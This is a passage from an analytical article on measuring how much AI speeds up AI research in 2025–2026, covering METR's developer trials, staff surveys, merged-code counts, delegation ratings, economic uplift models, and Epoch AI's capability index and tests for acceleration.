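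Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown dates from the time of models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and inexperience with the tools explains part of it, so it is poor evidence about AI in late 2026. The developers' overestimate now matters more than the slowdown, because most later figures rely on people's own estimates.

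METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and both extended to a reduction of at least 15%.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they would have to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the tasks on which AI helps most.

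A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which cuts the total from 40 hours to 29.6, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial finds a saving of only 10%.

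Other problems arose after the random draw. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some produced work of different quality with AI, such as code with more documentation or fewer tests. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time. If someone works on one task for an hour while an agent works on another, it isn't obvious which task the hour should count toward.

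METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but can't tell by how much. The refusals suggest that developers value AI highly, although the developers in the first trial also valued it while it was slowing them down. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

Each alternative METR is considering fixes some of these problems. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same set of tasks would stop people from choosing which to submit, but they would no longer be working on projects they know. Assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop people from withholding single tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more of them to detect the same effect. An AI company that ran this kind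 of trial on its own researchers would also have to accept slower work from half of them, and it would lose more work as AI gets more useful.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheaper than experiments, and they can include people who would refuse to give up AI for a month. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The survey asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work they produced with it.

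The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people use AI for tasks that are quick to do but not very important. Value is the better measure for estimating the effect on research, but people find it harder to judge.

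On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. In METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, AI slowed developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, and some respondents seem to have exaggerated. Seven people answered 10 or more to at least two value questions. METR could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

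The sample may also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which is consistent with large gains, but the choice was hypothetical.

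Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude work people took on only because AI made it easy, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may count it regardless. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower than fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

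The first trial suggests how large the correction might be. Those developers thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI, but they actually took 119% as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would lower Anthropic's figure from 4 to about 2.7. But there is no particular reason to expect Anthropic's staff to be off by the same factor. They have much more experience with AI, which could make their estimates more accurate, but they also work for a company that sells it, which could bias their estimates upward.

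METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 staff for its small sample, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. The poll of 130 fixes the sample size but may not fix the other two problems. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased about an employee's gains than the employee is. Greenblatt would rather hear from staff who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. Both suggestions would probably make answers more careful. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR still found the staff's reports of dramatic uplift hard to interpret when it investigated Anthropic later in the year, with access to team surveys and about 15 interviews.

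### Counting merged code

Companies can count what they produce instead of relying on people's impressions. Anthropic counts lines of merged code, meaning code that has passed review and joined the company's shared codebase. The number of lines the typical engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level by the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Most of the rise therefore took place within six months. Anthropic's article is inconsistent about the comparison period for the eightfold figure, giving it as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

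Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. The code may also be worse, although many Anthropic staff think Claude's code had roughly caught up with human code by mid-2026, after being worse in late 2025.

Judging whether the extra code was worth writing is even harder. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Customers presumably benefited, but no one would have spent four years on those fixes, so Claude didn't save Anthropic four years of work. Fixing product errors also does little to speed up research on the next model.

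### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of delegation, which the company hopes others will also publish. The paper also presents measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. One of the tasks it lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore drew up more than sixty specific tasks in AI research, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each by how much AI does:

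| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
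| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic rated its own work by examining Slack messages and other internal records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at level 3 or above for more than 90% of the work, but none of it was at level 5.

The rise from 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying change was. If Claude was just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up a level by August. The ratings also depend on judgement. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

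Even perfect ratings wouldn't be enough to calculate the uplift. Suppose that Claude leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and has little effect on the remaining 10%, measured by how long each would have taken without AI. If people now spend 50% as long on the work Claude leads and 80% as long on the work it collaborates on, they finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. If those figures are 10% and 40% instead, they finish about 2.6 times as fast, but Anthropic could report the same 26%.

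The measure is more useful for tracking how far people have moved from doing research to supervising it. If companies published ratings for each task, it would also show whether some kinds of work had stayed at level 2 while the rest moved up. But the list of tasks would need regular revision. For example, AI systems that share information directly might never need to write one another a summary memo, so automating that task would matter less than the list implies.

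### Why faster coding doesn't speed up everything

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, a 100-hour project takes 56.25 hours, provided it needs the same mix of work as before. The researcher completes projects 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 hours of work would remain, so the researcher could go at most twice as fast.

Anthropic has run into this limit. As its engineers produced more code, reviewing it became a new bottleneck. The company now has Claude check every proposed change before it merges, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The checks should reduce some of the reviewers' workload, but they don't help researchers decide which of a growing number of ideas to test.

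If Anthropic's engineers had kept the same mix of work, their code output would have risen only as much as everything else, to 1.78 times its earlier level in this example and to at most twice that level in any case. They merged eight times as much code as before, so they must be producing far more code for every hour of other work. It is unclear whether that extra code is worth much.

### Kwa's argument for more than twofold uplift

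METR researcher Thomas Kwa, first author on the group's time-horizon paper, argued in July 2026 that the amount of extra code researchers choose to write is probably evidence of its value. If researchers spend their time where it does the most good, they will write extra code only when it is worth at least as much as the other things they could be doing.

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula:

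research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code alone raises output by about 41%, so output keeps growing, but much more slowly than the amount of code.

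This formula fixes how easily code can stand in for other work, so Kwa also tried a more general version in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, can vary. The result hardly changes:

| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
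| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. That would free most of their coding time for other work, which raises output. When σ is high, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise. These effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

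Kwa then adjusted for AI helping more with routine code than with important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

Kwa's estimate would be too high if researchers used to spend less than half their time coding. Kwa set this share, β, to one half because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. In the basic formula, uplift falls to 2 if the share was a third and to 1.7 if it was a quarter. The estimate would also be too high if the increase in code came mostly from people working on products. The count covers anyone who has contributed code at Anthropic in the past year, and many of them aren't researchers.

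AI also writes longer code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. A factor of 1.83, roughly in the middle, would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise to eight times. This is a good reply if AI's style has stayed the same since then, but people may let AI's code grow longer as they read less of it.

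The assumption that people use their time well is the hardest to defend. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI for work they would never have done by hand, such as building a web page to view an agent's progress or redoing all of a project's statistics just to check one result. The formula accounts for extra code being less valuable, but only if people stop writing it when something else would be more useful. They may keep going because coding with AI is fun, or because they misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in the first trial did.

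Together, these objections lower the estimate considerably. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long and half of it is close to worthless, useful code has risen only 2.2-fold, and the uplift from the basic formula falls from 2.83 to about 1.5, which is close to Greenblatt's guess. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The code count and the surveys together make an uplift of 2 or more by mid-2026 seem likely, but the code count alone would not be enough to establish it.

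Anthropic could narrow the range with records it probably already has. A breakdown of how its researchers spend their time would help determine σ, because a high value would mean that coding now takes up most of their day and a low one that it takes up almost none. The company could also have AI remove unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code to see how much of the increase is padding.

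### How much uplift would double the pace of progress?

Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power for experiments and for training larger models. Anthropic's Mythos system card put AI's contribution well short of doubling the company's overall pace. It estimated that a doubling would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." If the observed uplift was 4, that means about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and calculated the effect in two steps:

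1. The pace of algorithmic research is uplift^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. With the same computing power, an uplift of 4 makes this research about 2.15 times as fast.
2. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. Speeding up only the algorithms gives ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

On these assumptions, doubling the overall pace of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt understands that the figure would be about 8 under a similar but more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By Greenblatt's calculation, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, well above Anthropic's twofold threshold.

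The answer depends heavily on the exponent for uplift. Redwood Research gives 0.55 as Greenblatt's best guess, but calls 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting these into the same calculation, along with 0.25 for comparison, gives:

| Exponent for uplift | Overall progress with an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times as fast | 5.3 |
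| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | 39 |

Anthropic's estimate is therefore closer to Greenblatt's than it first appears. It would follow from an exponent just below the range Greenblatt considers plausible, if experiments matter much more than researchers do. Whether they do depends on how easily labour and computing can substitute for each other, which is unsettled and also determines whether a chip shortage could stop a software intelligence explosion. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't check whether it reasoned this way.

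Anthropic may instead have been using the survey's figure as a rough index, not as a measure of true serial uplift. If true uplift was 1.5 when staff reported 4, they might report a far higher number by the time true uplift reached 5. In that case, "an order of magnitude" could be a reasonable guess about a future survey and still badly mislead anyone who put it into an economic model. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to say which it meant and what its leaders believed the uplift was.

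Kwa gives a figure of about 3.5 for the uplift needed to double the pace of research and development, lower than Greenblatt's 5.3. Kwa uses only the first step of Greenblatt's calculation, which leaves out progress from larger training runs. Greenblatt's figure is the better comparison for Anthropic's threshold, which concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Kwa's basic uplift estimate of 2.83 would make algorithmic research 1.77 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

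These conversions hold computing power constant, but companies keep buying more. If computing power triples each year, total research input grows about 1.6-fold a year under Greenblatt's first formula, even without help from AI. Kwa considers a case where computing power grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Research input would then be about five times as high, although AI's help would account for only a doubling. Rising difficulty would offset some of this increase, but a company could still progress very fast before uplift alone had doubled its research input.

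One can also work backward from a measured rate of progress to the uplift it implies. If the rate doubled entirely because researchers worked faster, that would imply an uplift of 5.3, which is more than Anthropic's staff reported in March. If faster researchers accounted for only 60% of the extra speed, an uplift of about 3.2 would be enough.

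## Checking whether AI progress has sped up

Researchers need to measure the rate of AI progress to estimate the uplift behind it and to apply Anthropic's threshold, which compares the present rate with an earlier one. Models soon score near the maximum on any single benchmark, which then can't measure further progress, so researchers use a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

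### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, relies on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Anson Ho and colleagues adapted it to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), partly to detect the sudden acceleration that automated AI research might cause. Every model has an ability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*:

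expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but only over a narrow range.

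Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so the fitting procedure estimates them together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B's ability 10 points above A's. B scores 27% on the second, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 10 points above B's ability and 20 points above A's. A has never taken the second benchmark, but we'd expect it to score about 12%.

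Epoch AI links 264 models in this way through 59 benchmarks, although most models have scores on only some of them. It first corrects the scores for lucky guesses and faulty questions, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. For example, a score of 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options counts as zero.

A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

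Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, according to *Epoch AI*, an entry in an online collection of notes. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 160 on one index doesn't necessarily represent the same capability as a 160 on the other.

### The change of method in November 2026

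Epoch AI used to estimate the uncertainty in its ECI scores by refitting the index to hundreds of resampled versions of the data. On 4 November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a wide range of possible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, then gives more weight to values that would make the observed benchmark scores likely. Each AI model's ECI is now the average of the resulting distribution, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold.

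Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Direct comparisons help when two intervals overlap. In the September data, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159 to 166) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159 to 165). A reader can't tell from those ranges alone how likely it is that Fable 5 is more capable.

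The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability. Epoch AI therefore treats it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points. A model's other results reduce the effect of this choice, but it still matters, as Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The strongest models, whose results would reveal an acceleration, tend to have more perfect scores than others.

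### Testing for a change of slope

The simplest test is to fit one straight line to the record scores, then two lines that meet at a break, and compare the errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the slope can change at the break. The tester therefore has to penalise the two-line fit for its extra parameters, or check both fits' predictions against data that wasn't used to make either.

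In an early test of this kind, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizon 40% faster since October 2024. The test assumes that the pace changed suddenly, at a single date. If the pace rose gradually, the test would still find a break, at a date when nothing in particular had happened.

A change in pace also takes time to detect. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the record score was rising by 14 points a year. If that pace doubled, the best model would be only 2.3 points above the old trend after two months, which is less than the usual error in a single score. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model extends five or six points above the trend, so a typical new record would take about five months to rise above that range. This delay is shorter than in the example of three curves that start alike,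 because a sudden doubling is easier to detect than a gradual one.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful public test so far. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

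| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| A line with at most one break | Changes once or not at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
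| Power law | Rises gently or steeply, depending on the exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted unseen data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It had decided before starting to compare the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

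Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same each time. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day. One of these filled in the gaps between records smoothly, so that a company couldn't appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

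Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Epoch AI tested the ranking of the curves by removing one observation or a small block of data at a time and checking whether a different curve then fit best. On any one measure, several accelerating curves fit about as well as the best one, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasting, because two straight lines imply that the pace changed once and then stayed constant, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it is still rising.

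The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, since Epoch AI knew that reasoning models would turn out to be a useful dividing line, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have. The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used to answer each question, so the study is good evidence of when progress sped up but weaker evidence of why.

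AI's help with research was probably not the main cause of the acceleration, which began months before METR's trial in early 2025. In that trial, AI tools were still slowing experienced developers down. So progress can speed up a great deal without a self-improving loop.

The 2024 acceleration also affects the choice of baseline. In the September data, the record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. Someone who used the older rate as the baseline would conclude that progress had already more than doubled. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by requiring twice the fastest rate seen without significant help from AI. On the ECI, that would be about 28 points a year.

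### The Mythos Preview jump

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published a chart of AECI scores. Earlier models had followed a straight line, and Mythos Preview was clearly above it. Working from the chart, an online analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, puts Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, two months should have added 2.6 points. Mythos Preview gained about 8, which put it roughly four months ahead of the trend.

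A lead of four months is much easier to establish than a new rate of progress. Anthropic calculated the new rate with the break in two different places:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second version depends almost entirely on one model and the date it was announced. A rise of 8 points in two months is about 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year. The estimate of 48 is lower than Anthropic's 67.4, so the reading of the chart may be somewhat off.

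Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the online analysis discuss several explanations:

- Anthropic may have used an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't repeat an increase of that size every two months.
- It may have been catching up with competitors that were ahead of it.
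- It may have been luck, since one point has little effect on the best estimate of a trend.
- Anthropic may have trained the model particularly for the kinds of task in its internal benchmarks, which Todd guesses contain more programming and agent work than Epoch AI's.
- Mythos Preview may have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length.
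- AI may have been speeding up Anthropic's research.

Todd considers luck, catching up and a large training run the most plausible explanations. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret. Todd also calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, which is evidence against AI's help being the main cause.

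The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, on which Mythos Preview appeared to be roughly on trend. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both charts use the same Anthropic data, so Naam's chart is not independent evidence against Anthropic's. Naam's chart compares Mythos Preview with the best models from every company, while Anthropic's compares it only with earlier Claude models. If a company had fallen behind and was now catching up, its progress would look normal on Naam's chart and remarkable on Anthropic's.

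### What later releases showed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was back on Anthropic's old trend. That is weak evidence against a lasting change, because Anthropic had probably finished much of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help. The record scores on Epoch AI's index over the following months are more informative. The trend in this table comes from record-setting reasoning models released up to June 2026:

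| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Trend at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | About 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | About 168 |

The industry as a whole kept to its old pace until September. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 then scored 174, about six points above the trend. That lead equals five months of progress, and the score is at the top of the 90% range that Epoch AI had calculated in September. But the score comes from the new Bayesian method and the trend from the old one, so the change of method may explain part of the gap.

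Progress in Anthropic's own models had been speeding up for longer. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, they gained about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or 11 a year. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 12.5 points, or 23 a year. The second rate is about twice the first, which is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast. However, each score could be wrong by two or three points, and different endpoints would give a different ratio.

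Catching up with the industry could explain this increase up to June, since Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry's trend when it came out and Fable 5 was slightly above it. It less easily explains the gains after June, because Anthropic already held the record by then and its models kept improving at about the same rate. At 23 points a year, they would have reached about 172 by November, close to what Fable 5.2 scored. If one or two more releases are as far above the old trend, chance will become a poor explanation too.

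### The objection that the scale has no equal units

This arithmetic assumes ten points always represent the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says they do, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope should mean faster progress. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has equal units.

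A thermometer has equal units, because each degree is the same increase in temperature, but a school exam doesn't. If three pupils score 3, 4 and 6 out of 10, the one who scored 6 is probably the best at mathematics, but we can't conclude that the gap in ability between the pupils who scored 4 and 6 is twice the gap between those who scored 3 and 4. Without equal units, we can rank AI models but can't tell how fast they are improving, or whether they are improving faster than before.

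The ECI gets its units from the logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 50% to 73%, but a different S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and count them as unequal. Lewis thinks this choice makes little difference to the overall picture. The more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. People design new ones to distinguish between the best models of the day, so an apparent change in the models may come from the tests instead.

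Lewis applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the subjects those models are best at. The new benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, or about twice as steep if the fitting procedure doesn't pull the slopes towards one another. If steeper benchmarks stretched the scale in proportion, a constant pace of 6 points a year would appear to rise to 9 or 12, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI observed. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the steeper slopes, because the index gives each benchmark its own slope to allow for such differences. But that allowance works only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve and measures the same underlying ability.

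METR's time horizon began to grow faster at about the same time, which would normally be good corroboration, but Lewis argues that this measure may have the same fault. METR's short tasks are mostly single steps, while its long tasks require many steps in a row. A small improvement on each step makes a large difference to the chance of completing a long task. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look like a speed-up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and Lewis finds that the trend bends at about that point.

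WeirdML fits both accounts. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it shouldn't show the false acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained models for WeirdML's unusual format, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data on the benchmark from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a change.

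One could separate these explanations by refitting the index so that each model's score depended only on benchmarks older than the model. If the acceleration still appeared, the new benchmarks couldn't have caused it. However, some older benchmarks are saturated, so the results for the newest models would be very uncertain.

The choice of units can change whether progress appears to have sped up, even when the data are sound. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year multiplies the time horizon by seven each year, and doubling the pace to 28 points would multiply it by 49. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, so if we measure progress in hours, one minor update was, implausibly, a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Most people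 would rather count doublings, but the data don't determine which unit to use.

### What survives the objection

Stretching or squeezing the scale can't change which of two models has the higher score, or when a model reaches a given score. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GLM-5.1, the first Chinese model to pass that score in Epoch AI's data, did so eight months later, a lag that doesn't depend on how the points are spaced.

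We can also compare how long two companies took to cover the same stretch of the scale, which doesn't require the scale's units to be equal. OpenAI went from 150 to about 162 in eight and a half months (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro), and Anthropic did so in six and a half (Opus 4.5 to Fable 5), but the errors in the scores are large enough to account for the difference. Equal units are also unnecessary for measuring how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score is falling, as Tadepalli did to estimate algorithmic progress.

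Such comparisons are less useful for deciding whether the whole field has sped up, because that requires comparing one stretch of the scale with a later one. Anthropic's threshold requires the same comparison. An assessor who says that the pace of progress has doubled should therefore name the measure and check whether the conclusion holds on measures that use different tests and units.

Revenue is one alternative, since it is measured in a fixed unit. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration may reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company earns $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows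 tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. The top score on a capability index can likewise start rising faster when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

### Progress on tasks that are hard to grade

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April study consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in these subjects, so companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The balance between the two subjects also affects a model's score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version. At the recent pace, six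 points is about five months of progress, so adding more mathematics benchmarks could make a model like Astra look months more advanced.

Epoch AI has tried to measure what such tests miss by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 is 10 points above Fable 5.1 on that index, which is more than eight months' progress at the old pace. It may have improved at Epoch AI's work too, but not by enough to pass.

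In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Epoch AI's results support the claim that there is a gap. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because a few test rounds in one office aren't enough to measure the rate of progress on open-ended work. METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks found no growing gap, but it covered only work that a computer could grade.

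AI research includes both kinds of work, so AI could speed up the easily checked part long before the rest, and the ECI would mostly reflect that part. To find out whether open-ended research is also speeding up, someone would have to give successive models the same projects for several years and have the same people grade the results to the same standard.

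## Finding the cause of a speed-up: the 2026 investigation at Anthropic

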